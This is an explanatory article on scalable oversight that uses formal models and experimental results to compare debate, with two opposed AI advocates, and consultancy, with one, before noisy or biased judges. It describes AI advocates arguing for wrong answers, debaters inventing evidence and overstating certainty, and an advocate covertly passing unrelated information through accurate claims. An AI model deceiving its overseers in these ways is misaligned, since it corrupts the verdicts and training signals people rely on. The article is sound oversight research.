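# One advocate or two: consultancy and debate before a noisy judge in formal models

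## The two protocols and the question the models ask

Debate and consultancy are two procedures for getting correct answers from AI systems that know more than the person questioning them. In both, a judge must pick the correct one of two answers and relies on better informed advocates whose reward depends on convincing the judge. Consultancy has one advocate, while debate has two who argue for opposite answers. Both belong to the study of scalable oversight, the problem of how a weaker supervisor (a person or a smaller AI model) can check and steer the work of a stronger system.

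Two advocates intuitively seem better than one because the second can expose what the first hides. But a second advocate also gives the judge more argument to misread, and one side in every debate is defending the wrong answer. A few mathematical models and simulations test how unreliable the judge can be, how strong the judge's prior opinions can be, and how far ahead of the judge the advocates can be before the advantage of debate disappears or reverses.

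### A question the judge cannot check

In "The Cool War", an old science-fiction story, a Russian spy named Pashkov sells small arms to two Cubans. Two possible explanations are that he needs a scapegoat for his own scheme and that he hopes the Cubans will make trouble for the Americans. A careful reader can tell that the first is correct. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) put the question to judges who had not read the story and could not consult it. The judges saw only what experts who had read it chose to write and quote.

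In the consultancy session, the single expert defended the wrong answer. The expert kept citing Pashkov's line to the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge grew suspicious and asked what a dishonest debater would cite for the other side. The expert mentioned that the police later arrest the Cubans but left out that Pashkov had planted evidence against them. After a long exchange, the judge put 60% on the wrong answer but said the expert might be hiding something.

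The debate on the same question also started badly, with the judge leaning 70 to 30 towards the wrong answer. Two turns later, the opposing debater quoted the passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, taken from the Cubans, on the front seat of a stolen car. The judge ended 99% confident in the right answer. Michael and colleagues call these transcripts cherry-picked, so they illustrate the mechanics but are not evidence of how often either procedure works.

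### The protocols step by step

Debate came first. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge reads the exchange and decides who wins. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain equals the other's loss.

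Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing where to go on vacation. One agent answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to consider everything that bears on the choice, because the agents pick out the one line of argument that decides it. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in such a game, which they treat as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting.

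Michael and colleagues changed the game in order to measure it. Their debaters do not choose their answers, and the procedure runs as follows:

1. The experimenters take a question with one correct and one incorrect answer and assign the two answers to the two debaters at random.
2. The judge reads the question and both answers and writes down a probability for each.
3. The debaters write opening statements at the same time, neither seeing the other's.
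4. The judge comments or asks questions, and the debaters reply in turn, using short quotations that the software certifies as verbatim. After each round the judge revises the probabilities and chooses whether to continue.
5. When the judge stops, each debater's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to that debater's answer. The judge's score is the logarithm of the probability on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time the judge chose to continue.

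The logarithm rewards judges for reporting what they believe. Without the length penalty, a judge who ends at 99% on the correct answer scores about −0.01, one who ends at 50% scores −1, and the misled judge in the Pashkov consultancy, who ends at 40%, scores about −1.32.

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as the baseline for this experiment. It keeps the judge, the question and both visible answers but removes one expert. A coin flip decides whether the remaining expert, the consultant, defends the correct or the incorrect answer. The consultant may write up to 1,500 characters per turn, including up to 500 of quotation. Both limits are twice a debater's, so that the judge receives the same amount of argument per round under both protocols.

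A coin flip decides which answer the consultant argues for, so the consultant lies half the time. Michael and colleagues meant this as an explicit worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true from false, this method rewards outputs that merely sound true.

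The even split also has a statistical reason, which one of the experimenters explained in a comment on Roger's (2024) post *Open consultancy*. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge who agrees with everything it says scores 90% without supervising it. When a coin picks the side, blind agreement scores 50%, so any accuracy above that must come from something the judge learned. Open consultancy, in which the advocate picks its own side, lacks this property.

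Later studies have kept the consultancy baseline. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran each question twice, once with the consultant on each side, instead of choosing the side by coin flip. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses the same design, with a fixed three turns per debater.

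### What the terms mean

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge's verdict is correct. Under consultancy, it averages over cases with an honest consultant and cases with a dishonest one. If the two are equally common, and the judge is right 90% of the time with an honest consultant and 50% of the time with a dishonest one, judge accuracy is 70%. That figure alone does not show that most of the errors occur with dishonest consultants.

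Comparing the protocols by accuracy alone also leaves out everything a judge picks up besides the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows formally that an advocate can win with accurate claims and still have some freedom in how it reports them, which it can use to pass on information about an unrelated matter.

One protocol strictly dominates another if its judge accuracy is higher at every value of some quantity in the range considered. Suppose debate beats consultancy by ten points with reliable judges but loses by one point with very unreliable ones. Debate might well be better on average, but it does not strictly dominate consultancy, which matters to someone who has to work with unreliable judges.

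Convincingness is the score a judge gives to the best case an advocate can make for an answer. Each question therefore has two scores, one for the correct answer and one for the incorrect answer, and in the simplest models a debate judge picks the answer with the higher score. Judge noise is variation in these scores that is unrelated to which answer is correct, for example because a quotation happens to be vivid or the judge is tired. The usual measure of noise is its standard deviation, σ, which is roughly the typical size of this variation.

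Prior belief is the probability that the judge gives to each answer before hearing anyone. Michael and colleagues used nearly neutral judges. In 91% of their debates the judge started between 45% and 55%, as one would expect with fictional stories that the judge has not read. Judges of public controversies start further from neutral. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) used claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which some judges held mainstream beliefs and others were sceptical.

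The capability gap is how much more the advocates know, or can do, than the judge. When the gap is in information, as when an advocate has read a story and the judge has not, a well-chosen quotation can close part of it. Showing the judge more text may not help when the gap is in skill, such as when an advocate is better at mathematics. Kenton and colleagues tested tasks with both kinds of gap.

### A verdict as a decision and as a reward

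A judge's verdict can be used to settle a question or to train an advocate. Someone who will act on the answer needs that particular verdict to be right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a user deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a situation structured like consultancy. In training, nobody acts on the individual verdict. The training algorithm uses it as a score, to make the advocate more likely to argue in ways that scored well. Irving and colleagues had training in mind, and in their proposal, the agents can answer without debating once training is over.

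The two uses are sensitive to different mistakes. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, argue that a judge who accepts a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas a judge who rejects a right answer only withholds a reward. Two judges can be equally accurate but differ in which of these mistakes they make. If 50 of 100 proposed answers are correct, a lenient judge who accepts all the correct answers and 20 incorrect ones is 80% accurate, as is a strict judge who rejects all the incorrect answers and 20 correct ones. Yet 20 of the 70 answers that the lenient judge rewards are wrong (about 29%), while the strict judge rewards no wrong answers.

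Random errors in the judge's verdicts also matter more to a user with a single question, who relies on one verdict, than to an advocate in training, which receives many. Errors that the advocate cannot predict tend to cancel out over many verdicts, so what it learns depends mostly on which arguments score better on average. The advocate can also learn to exploit errors that all lean the same way, since these do not cancel. The protocol that gives the best single verdict may therefore not give the best reward.

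Most experiments measure verdicts without training any model on them. Kenton and colleagues say that they only prompted existing models to play the roles, and that the theory behind debate offers guarantees only for debaters whose training has converged. In an online discussion of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, they still defend scoring the judge's answer rather than the consultant's, arguing that this is the feedback a consultant would receive in training. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained some advocates to win debates and others to persuade a judge with no opponent present.

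### Why use a formal model

The ideal experiment would add a second advocate and change nothing else, but this is hard to arrange. Michael and colleagues report that judges were 84% accurate with debate between people and 74% accurate with consultancy. However, they developed the consultancy baseline only in June 2023, four months into collecting debates, and the set of participants changed over those months. They checked their analysis with partial controls.

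Elasky and colleagues compared five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, on two kinds of task that differed considerably in difficulty. They are interested in how much better the critic is than the judge at spotting wrong answers, but acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate this advantage from general differences in capability. They add that direct comparison is difficult because earlier studies differ in protocol, task and judge.

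A modeler can add a second advocate and change nothing else. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) is an example from economics. An informed source observes a fact and reports on it to a receiver, who must choose between two actions. The source prefers one of the actions and may misreport. Sanesi and Vaccari then add a second source, which observes the same fact and has the opposite bias. They leave the receiver's problem as it was, so any difference in how well the receiver chooses comes from the second source.

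The conclusions hold only as far as the assumptions do. For example, Roger's simplest model assumes that putting two cases side by side changes neither one's convincingness score, which he himself describes as somewhat unrealistic. A commenter on his post objected that comparing the cases is the entire point of debate, and that the same argument could persuade a judge on its own but fail next to a rival. This disagreement is about an input to the model, and experiments with people and AI models can help settle it.

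Between them, the models vary seven things:

- judge noise, from a judge whose scores track the truth closely to one whose scores are mostly accident;
- the judge's prior belief, which may be neutral, or may favour the correct or the incorrect answer;
- who picks the side that an advocate defends, chance or the advocate;
- rebuttal, that is, whether advocates can reply to each other's arguments or only present their own case;
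- the capability gap between advocates and judge;
- the kind of evidence allowed, since some models let advocates claim anything and others let them withhold evidence but never fake it;
- the cost of lying, which in Sanesi and Vaccari's model rises with the distance between a report and the truth.

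## How judge noise affects one argument and two

A second argument may not help a judge, but it cannot do harm if the judge can recognize that it is worthless and keep the original verdict. This reasoning depends on assumptions that real judges and advocates often break.

### Why a second argument should not hurt

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes an ideal judge who keeps a running total. The total starts at the judge's initial log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other. Each message then shifts the total by the logarithm of a second ratio, the probability of the message if the first answer is correct divided by its probability if the second is correct. An irrelevant message is equally likely either way, so its ratio is 1 and it leaves the total unchanged.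 A judge who gets every shift right is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other way of deciding from the same messages makes fewer errors.

Chen and colleagues prove that discarding messages never lowers a Bayes-optimal judge's error rate, and raises it if the missing messages would sometimes have reversed the verdict. They had in mind debaters who drop their disagreements to reach a consensus, but the result also applies to consultancy, which amounts to a debate in which a coin flip deletes one side's case. So if each side would make the same arguments in both settings, a Bayes-optimal judge is at least as accurate with debate as with consultancy.

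For debate to lose, at least one of three assumptions has to fail:

- The arguments are fixed, so an advocate writes the same case whether or not it has an opponent.
- The judge uses the arguments optimally.
- The budget is equal in the sense that the judge gives the first argument as much attention as before, and consultancy does not get extra argument to make up for the missing side.

There is some evidence against each assumption. The assumption that arguments stay fixed is doubtful because winning a debate may call for a different kind of argument. In the game that Chen and colleagues analyse, debaters can send any message without penalty and care only about the verdict. In one stable outcome, both send messages unrelated to the truth and the judge ignores them, so even an ideal judge learns nothing from the debate. In their experiments, they asked models such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama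 3.1, which newer systems have long overtaken, to detect errors in another model's answers. Competing debaters invented evidence and overstated their certainty, and for four of the six pairs of models, the score after debate was 14 to 45 points below what the better of the two achieved alone. This compares debate with a model working alone, not with consultancy, so it doesn't show whether a single advocate would have done less damage.

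It is easiest to test whether judges use a debate transcript optimally when they answer both before and after reading it, because each could have kept its first answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%. The fall narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.068), so it might be chance. If it is real, Claude Sonnet 4 did not use the transcripts optimally, since it would have done better by ignoring them.

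A second argument can also lead a judge to do less checking of its own. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts to see how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the answer themselves. For one judge, gpt-oss-20B, the rate was 67–82% when it heard only the model defending its answer and 16–31% when a critic also took part. With the critic present, the judge started to summarize the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Its verdicts were neither more nor less accurate as a result.

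### The base case

The simplest model of judge noise makes all three assumptions in debate's favor, and adding the second argument takes nothing away from the first. Each argument gets a convincingness score, drawn from a normal distribution with mean +ε if the argument defends the correct answer and −ε if it defends the incorrect one. Both distributions have standard deviation σ, and the noise in the two scores is independent. The judge starts out neutral between the two answers, and a consultant is equally likely to defend either.

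The results depend only on the signal-to-noise ratio, x = ε/σ. Their formulas use the normal distribution function Φ(z), which is the share of a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below z. So Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84.1% and Φ(2) is 97.7%.

In consultancy, the judge sees one score. A positive score is more likely to come from a correct answer and a negative score from an incorrect one, so a calibrated judge accepts the consultant's answer when the score is above zero. A correct answer scores above zero with probability Φ(x), where x = ε/σ, and an incorrect answer scores below zero with the same probability, so the judge's accuracy is Φ(x).

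In debate, the judge sees both scores and picks the answer with the higher one. The correct answer's score exceeds the incorrect answer's by 2ε on average. The scores are independent, so their variances add to 2σ², and the difference has standard deviation √2·σ. The judge is right when the difference is positive, so accuracy is Φ(2ε/(√2·σ)) = Φ(√2·x). The second argument doubles the signal but increases the noise by only about 41%.

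| Signal-to-noise ratio x | Consultancy, Φ(x) | Debate, Φ(√2·x) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54.0% | 55.6% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 76.0% | 6.9 |
| 0.83 | 79.7% | 88.0% | 8.3 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 92.1% | 8.0 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 99.8% | 2.0 |

Debate is more accurate than consultancy here at every positive x, because √2·x is larger than x. The advantage varies a lot with x and is largest where the two accuracy curves have the same slope, which happens when √2·e^(−x²) = e^(−x²/2). Solving gives x = √(ln 2), or about 0.83, where the gap is about 8.3 percentage points.

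With very noisy judges, the accuracy of both protocols approaches one half and the gap between them disappears. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) contains the same limit in a quite different model, where a judge of limited capability chooses between the final answers of two stronger consultants. As the judge gets weaker, its chance of choosing the correct answer approaches one half, and debate cannot raise it.

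The gap also closes with very reliable judges, but percentage points are misleading here. At x = 2, a judge makes about 23 errors per 1,000 questions with consultancy and about 2 with debate, a tenfold reduction. At x = 1, debate gains 8 points but only halves the errors. Someone who needs very few wrong verdicts would care much more about the tenfold reduction.

Everything so far assumes that ε is positive, meaning that correct answers are on average easier to defend. On questions where a popular misconception makes the wrong answer more convincing, ε is negative, and a judge who doesn't know this will keep trusting the higher score. At x = −0.5, the judge is right 30.9% of the time with consultancy and 24.0% with debate. Debate does worse because comparing two arguments makes the judge's choice depend more on the average difference between them, even when that difference favors the wrong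 answer.

### The same √2 in signal detection theory

Psychologists worked out this mathematics decades ago for a different purpose. As Landy explains in *Signal Detection Theory*, the theory models how an observer decides whether something is there when the evidence is noisy, as when a person on a foggy night thinks they hear footsteps. The observer reduces the evidence to one number, which tends to be higher when somebody is approaching, and says "yes" if the number exceeds a criterion.

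A consultancy judge has a yes/no task, deciding whether the consultant's answer is correct. Debate corresponds to what psychologists call two-alternative forced choice, in which an observer gets two samples and has to say which one contains the signal. The standard measure of how well an observer can tell signal from noise is d′ ("d prime"), the distance between the signal and noise means in units of the standard deviation. Landy shows that if the noise is independent, d′ in forced choice is √2 times d′ in the yes/no task.

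Since the means here are +ε and −ε, the yes/no d′ equals 2x. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* (Lesmes, Lu and colleagues, 2015) defines an observer's threshold as the signal strength at which d′ = 1. This threshold corresponds to x = 0.5 in the table, where the judge's accuracy is 69.1% with one argument and 76.0% with two.

The theory also applies when the noise does not follow a bell curve. Suppose a consultancy judge gradually becomes more lenient. The receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, is the curve that plots the share of honest consultants the judge believes against the share of dishonest consultants it believes at each level of leniency. Ashby and Wenger (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, prove that the area under this curve equals the same observer's accuracy in forced choice, whatever the shape of the noise. An experimenter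 who collects graded ratings in consultancy could therefore predict the judge's accuracy in debate before running any debates, as long as the scores stay fixed and their noise is independent.

A geometric argument extends the base case. A judge with a particular level of leniency sits at one point on the curve, and straight lines join that point to the bottom-left and top-right corners of the plot. The area under those two lines equals the judge's accuracy in consultancy when half the consultants are honest. If the curve bends downward throughout, it lies on or above both lines, so the area under it is at least as large. The curve has this shape whenever a higher score always means the answer is more likely to be correct, and Ashby and Wenger report that the curves measured in perception experiments have this shape. For all such kinds of noise, debate is at least as accurate as consultancy,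 however strict or lenient the judge is.

### Two arguments for the same answer

In the base case, debate has twice as much argument as consultancy, so some or all of its advantage might come from quantity rather than opposition. Another result in Ashby and Wenger helps to separate the two effects. An ideal observer who gets r independent samples of the same stimulus has a d′ √r times as large as with one sample. With two samples the factor is √2, the same as in forced choice.

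If a consultant presents two arguments for its answer and the noise in the judge's scores is independent, the judge's accuracy is also Φ(√2·x). The judge averages the two scores, which leaves the mean at ε and reduces the standard deviation to σ/√2. Under these assumptions, adding an opponent helps the judge no more than adding a second independent argument from the same side.

Limited attention leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the judge has a fixed amount of reading time, and halving the time spent on an argument doubles the variance of its score. A debate judge who splits the time evenly sees two scores, each with variance 2σ². Their difference has mean 2ε and standard deviation 2σ, so accuracy is Φ(x). A consultancy judge who spends all the time on one argument is equally accurate, so debate loses its entire base-case advantage when total reading time is the same.

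Real observers also gain less from repetition than the theory allows. Ashby and Wenger note that people's d′ rises more slowly than √r, most likely because people don't remember every sample perfectly. A judge reading a long exchange presumably has the same trouble, whether the exchange involves one advocate or two.

To test the effect of quantity, Elasky and colleagues replaced the single consultant with two independent ones on programming problems, but this did not close the gap with debate. They attribute this to the second consultant adding more advocacy but no independent check. Two defences of the same answer are probably convincing or unconvincing for much the same reasons, so in the noise model their noise is far from independent. Whether debate beats an equal quantity of one-sided argument therefore depends on how the noise in different arguments is related.

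### Noise that the arguments share

Let ρ be the correlation between the noise in the two debaters' scores. At ρ = 1 the noise always raises or lowers both scores together, at ρ = 0 the noise in one score is unrelated to the noise in the other, and at ρ = −1 noise that raises one score lowers the other by the same amount. The difference between the scores still averages 2ε, but its variance becomes 2σ²(1 − ρ), so judge accuracy in debate is Φ(√2·x/√(1 − ρ)).

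The expression for debate is a special case of a formula from the 1920s. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, the psychologist Thurstone wanted to measure qualities such as the excellence of handwriting by having people compare specimens in pairs. His law, given in full in *Three Psychophysical Laws*, divides the true distance between two specimens by √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂) to determine how often people will prefer the better one. Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of people's impressions of the two specimens, and r is the correlation between those impressions. Setting both standard deviations to σ and the distance to 2ε gives the expression for debate.

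Thurstone also asked where the correlation would come from. A person in a generous mood sees more excellence than usual in both specimens, which makes the correlation positive. A debate judge may also be in a generous mood, or may be impressed by confident prose or long quotations. If both debaters write that way, the effect raises both scores and cancels when the judge compares them. A consultancy judge has only one score, so the effect doesn't cancel, and the judge's mood could explain a high score as well as the quality of the answer could.

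Correlation has the opposite effect when both arguments are on the same side. A judge's generous mood raises both of the consultant's scores, so averaging them does not remove its effect. If the noise in the two scores has correlation ρ, accuracy is Φ(√2·x/√(1 + ρ)). The table below compares the two protocols at x = 0.5 with an equal number of arguments.

| Correlation ρ between the two scores | One argument from each side | Two arguments for one answer |
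|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 71.8% | 84.1% |
| 0 | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| 0.5 | 84.1% | 71.8% |
| 0.9 | 98.7% | 69.6% |

Positive correlation seems more likely than negative in both columns, because the same judge reads both arguments in one sitting and the advocates are often copies of one model. If so, debate has an advantage that consultancy cannot match by adding text. The 98.7% should not be taken too literally, because some noise always comes from a single argument, such as from an unusually vivid quotation, and never cancels.

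Negative correlation arises when the whole dispute depends on one piece of evidence. If both debaters rely on the same ambiguous passage and the judge misreads it, one case looks better and the other looks worse by the same amount. At ρ = −1, the second score is the first one reversed, so the debate judge learns nothing more from it and accuracy drops back to Φ(x).

Thurstone's example of negative correlation was contrast, where people who have just seen a fine specimen rate its neighbour lower. If two arguments contrast in this way, each lowering the other's score by a fixed fraction of its own, the difference between the scores grows but keeps its sign, so every verdict stays the same. Thurstone thought that contrast was slight for complex material like handwriting and set the correlation to zero there, which produces the factor 1.4142, or √2, in the simplest version of his law.

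### A judge who is too gullible or too strict

In the base case, the consultancy judge accepts an answer when its score is above zero. Choosing this threshold requires knowing the typical scores of correct and incorrect answers, and a judge facing an unfamiliar advocate may know neither. Let t be the threshold the judge actually uses. A gullible judge has a negative t and accepts weak cases, while an overly strict judge has a positive t and rejects decent ones.

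The judge is now right about honest consultants with probability Φ((ε − t)/σ) and about dishonest ones with probability Φ((ε + t)/σ). Consultancy accuracy is the average of the two. With x = 1 and t = σ, the judge believes 50% of honest consultants and rejects 97.7% of dishonest ones, for an average of 73.9%. A gullible judge with t = −σ has the same average with the two figures swapped. A calibrated judge is right 84.1% of the time, and accuracy falls to 81.2% when the threshold is off by half of σ and to 57.9% when it is off by 2σ.

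Debate accuracy stays at 92.1% throughout, because the judge only compares the two scores and doesn't need a threshold. At t = σ, the gap between debate and consultancy has therefore grown from 8 points to 18. Debate also keeps this advantage when both get an equal budget, since hearing more argument from the same consultant doesn't correct a gullible judge's threshold.

Landy reports that when one answer becomes more probable or more profitable, people typically move their threshold in the right direction but not far enough, and that in some experiments the threshold drifted from trial to trial. Drift also lowers consultancy accuracy, as a generous mood does. If the threshold is right on average but varies with standard deviation σ, consultancy accuracy at x = 1 falls from 84.1% to 76.0%, while debate accuracy again stays the same.

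Forced choice has its own bias, however. Landy notes that observers often favour one of the two positions in which the signal can appear. A debate judge might similarly favour whoever speaks first. If one position carries a bonus of σ, debate accuracy at x = 1 falls from 92.1% to 87.2%, about half the drop that a threshold error of the same size causes in consultancy. Experimenters can also address position bias by presenting each debate in both orders, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* did.

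Several experimental results look like threshold errors. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, human judges' accuracy on claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Consultancy tended to make judges more confident whether or not they were right, as one would expect if they gave a one-sided case too much credit.

Elasky and colleagues likewise found that hearing only the model that had proposed an answer made judges more willing to endorse that answer, whether it was right or wrong. In the three pairings of models where debate helped, adding a critic cut the rate at which judges endorsed wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed the rate at which they rejected right ones. One of these judges, Claude Opus 4.5, was initially too strict, rejecting too many correct answers before it read any arguments.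 The largest change in its verdict counts was that it accepted more correct answers. So debate seems to have moved both gullible and strict judges towards the middle.

Elasky and colleagues' setup matches the model imperfectly, because their judges had to accept or reject a single proposed answer and the critic was free to agree with it. Their version of debate therefore still had a threshold. But they also found that debate's advantage depended on the judge's instructions. In one pairing, a simpler prompt cut the advantage from 14.0 to 7.3 points on a score that weights correct and incorrect proposals equally, almost entirely by improving performance in consultancy. A prompt that improved the judge's threshold would have this effect, although they did not test that explanation.

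Noise and a bad threshold both lower accuracy in consultancy, so overall accuracy does not show which is responsible, but they lead to different predictions for debate. Take two judges who are each 73.9% accurate in consultancy. The first is equally accurate with honest and dishonest consultants, which implies no threshold error and an x of about 0.64, so this judge should reach about 82% in debate. The second accepts 97.7% of honest consultants but also 50% of dishonest ones, which implies x = 1 and a threshold biased toward acceptance, so this judge should reach 92%.

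Michael and colleagues' human judges were 74% accurate with consultancy and 84% accurate with debate, close to the prediction for a noisy but well-calibrated judge. The agreement is weak evidence, though, because the base case leaves out the longer turns their consultants had and the replies their debaters made to each other.

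## What the judge believes before hearing anyone

The base case assumes a neutral judge, which fits questions about a story the judge has not read. On most real questions, the judge already leans towards one answer, and that lean changes how much a second argument can add.

### Adding a prior to the base case

Suppose the judge gives probability π to one of the two answers, called the favored answer, and is calibrated, so that favored answers are correct with frequency π. The judge starts with log-odds L = ln(π/(1−π)), and the arguments then raise or lower the log-odds.

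The size of the shift depends on the separation d (the d′ of signal detection theory), which is 2x for the single score in consultancy and 2√2·x for the difference between two scores in debate.

If the favored answer is correct, the shift follows a normal distribution with mean d²/2 and standard deviation d. The judge keeps the favored answer when L plus the shift is above zero, which has probability Φ(d/2 + L/d). If the favored answer is incorrect, the mean shift is −d²/2, and the judge abandons the answer with probability Φ(d/2 − L/d). Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives

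accuracy = π·Φ(d/2 + L/d) + (1−π)·Φ(d/2 − L/d).

At π = 0.5, L is zero and the formula reduces to the base case. The table shows the effect of a stronger prior when x = 0.5.

| Prior on the favored answer | Ignoring all arguments | Consultancy | Debate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 69.1% | 76.0% | 6.9 |
| 70% | 70% | 74.7% | 79.6% | 4.9 |
| 80% | 80% | 81.4% | 84.2% | 2.8 |
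| 90% | 90% | 90.1% | 90.9% | 0.8 |
| 99% | 99% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 0.0 |

Debate is always at least as accurate as consultancy, but at a prior of 90% its advantage is almost gone. Neither protocol helps this judge much, who would be right 90% of the time without listening to anyone. A single score overturns the prior only if it counts against the favored answer by at least 2.2 standard deviations, and few scores do. With clearer arguments (x = 1) and the same prior, accuracy rises to 93.0% for consultancy and 96.1% for debate.

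### When the prior is wrong

The averages in the table combine judges who lean toward the right answer with judges who lean toward the wrong one, and a second argument affects the two groups very differently. At x = 0.5, if a judge is 90% confident in the wrong answer, one argument corrects the mistake about 4% of the time and two correct it about 20% of the time. If an equally confident judge favors the right answer, one argument misleads it 0.3% of the time and two mislead it 1.2% of the time.

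For a calibrated judge, the corrections slightly outweigh the extra mistakes. Real judges may not be calibrated, and overconfidence restores much of debate's advantage. A judge who always starts out 90% confident but is right only 70% of the time reaches 71.1% accuracy with consultancy and 75.1% with debate.

Consultancy can be more accurate than debate when the judge is underconfident. If the same judge's favored answer is right 99% of the time, accuracy is 98.7% with consultancy and 98.0% with debate, because the second argument gives the judge more chances to abandon a correct answer. The two protocols are equally accurate when the favored answer is right about 95% of the time.

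### AI judges with an assigned belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* allows a test because it splits judges by whether their initial belief was right or wrong. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological topics. Each topic also had a true and a false general belief. For example, a judge might wrongly believe that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and then have to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them and gave up.

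Claude Opus 4.5 played every advocate. The judges were 507 people, divided among five conditions, and eight AI models. The people reported their own general beliefs, while in the main AI experiments the researchers assigned the judge a belief in its instructions. Judges answered the specific question before and after reading the arguments. They are grouped by general belief, so some judges with a wrong belief still gave the right answer at first.

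Among the AI models, only Claude Sonnet 4 served as judge in both protocols. With consultancy, its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when it started with the right belief and rose from 11% to 21% when it started with the wrong one. With debate, its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the right belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the wrong one. Averaged over both beliefs, accuracy barely changed under either protocol, so reporting only the average would have hidden these changes.

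The two changes seen with debate are small enough to be due to chance. However, the researchers also ran seven experiments with panels of AI judges, in which each judge read the debate alone before any discussion. In all seven, debate made judges more accurate if their initial belief was right and less accurate if it was wrong.

These figures contradict the formula, in which two arguments always correct a mistaken judge more often than one. When Claude Sonnet 4 had the wrong belief and started with the wrong answer, consultancy, with one argument, corrected it in 36 of 178 cases (20%), and debate, with two, in 13 of 172 (8%). When it had the right belief and started with the right answer, consultancy misled it in 22% of cases and debate in 4%.

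The study attributes the consultancy result to the judge deferring to the only advocate it heard. The consultant argued for each statement equally often, so complete deference would bring both groups to 50%, and both did move towards 50%. The formula instead assumes that the judge gives a single argument exactly the weight it deserves.

Some of the stability under debate may also come from a difference in the instructions. Before the final verdict, the researchers reminded the debate judge, but not the consultancy judge, of its earlier answer.

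The other large commercial models judged only debates, and they did not all behave like Claude Sonnet 4.

| Judge | Right belief, before → after | Wrong belief, before → after | Right first answers abandoned under the wrong belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% | 23 of 26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% | 28 of 33 |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% | 24 of 35 |
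| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% | 9 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% | 7 of 7 |

GPT-5.2 moved further towards whichever belief it had, while debate helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro under either belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro abandoned about 21% of its wrong answers, close to the 20% in the worked example. But this judge's x need not be 0.5, so the match is probably a coincidence.

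The last column, calculated from the study's reversal rates, is harder to reconcile with the model. If correct answers are easier to defend on average, a judge who initially leans towards the correct answer should keep it more than half the time, however noisy the scores are. But judges with the wrong belief abandoned 91 of 113 correct first answers, about 80%.

One possible reason is that the scores depend on what the judge believes, so a true argument sounds weak to a judge who holds the wrong general view. The model rules this out because it adds the prior to evidence that every judge would score the same way. The first answer may also have been a poor measure of the prior. The final instructions told judges not to rely on general knowledge, but the question about their first answer had no such rule. A judge that used general knowledge to get the first answer right may have set it aside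 for the verdict, even though the final instructions repeated that answer and told the judge to consider it. The researchers acknowledge that judges may have been following instructions more than revising beliefs.

With the three small open models, the order of the arguments is also a problem. Gemma-3-4B, with no assigned belief, was right 67.7% of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 27.3% when it came second. Averaged over the two orders, its accuracy fell from 72.3% before debate to 47.5% after. Order mattered more than content for this judge, and no value of x can represent that effect.

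Without assigned beliefs, the large models answered 84–93% of questions correctly before reading any arguments. The formula allows little gain at such priors, and the accuracy of GPT-4o and both Gemini models changed by only a few points. But the formula doesn't allow for losses, and Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy dropped significantly with consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, and also fell with debate.

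### What people did with one argument and two

The human judges in the same study behaved more like the model, at least in debate. Accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among judges with the right general belief, and from 20.0% to 44.4% among those with the wrong one. Neither gain is significant alone, but the overall gain is. With consultancy, accuracy fell by two or three percentage points in both groups.

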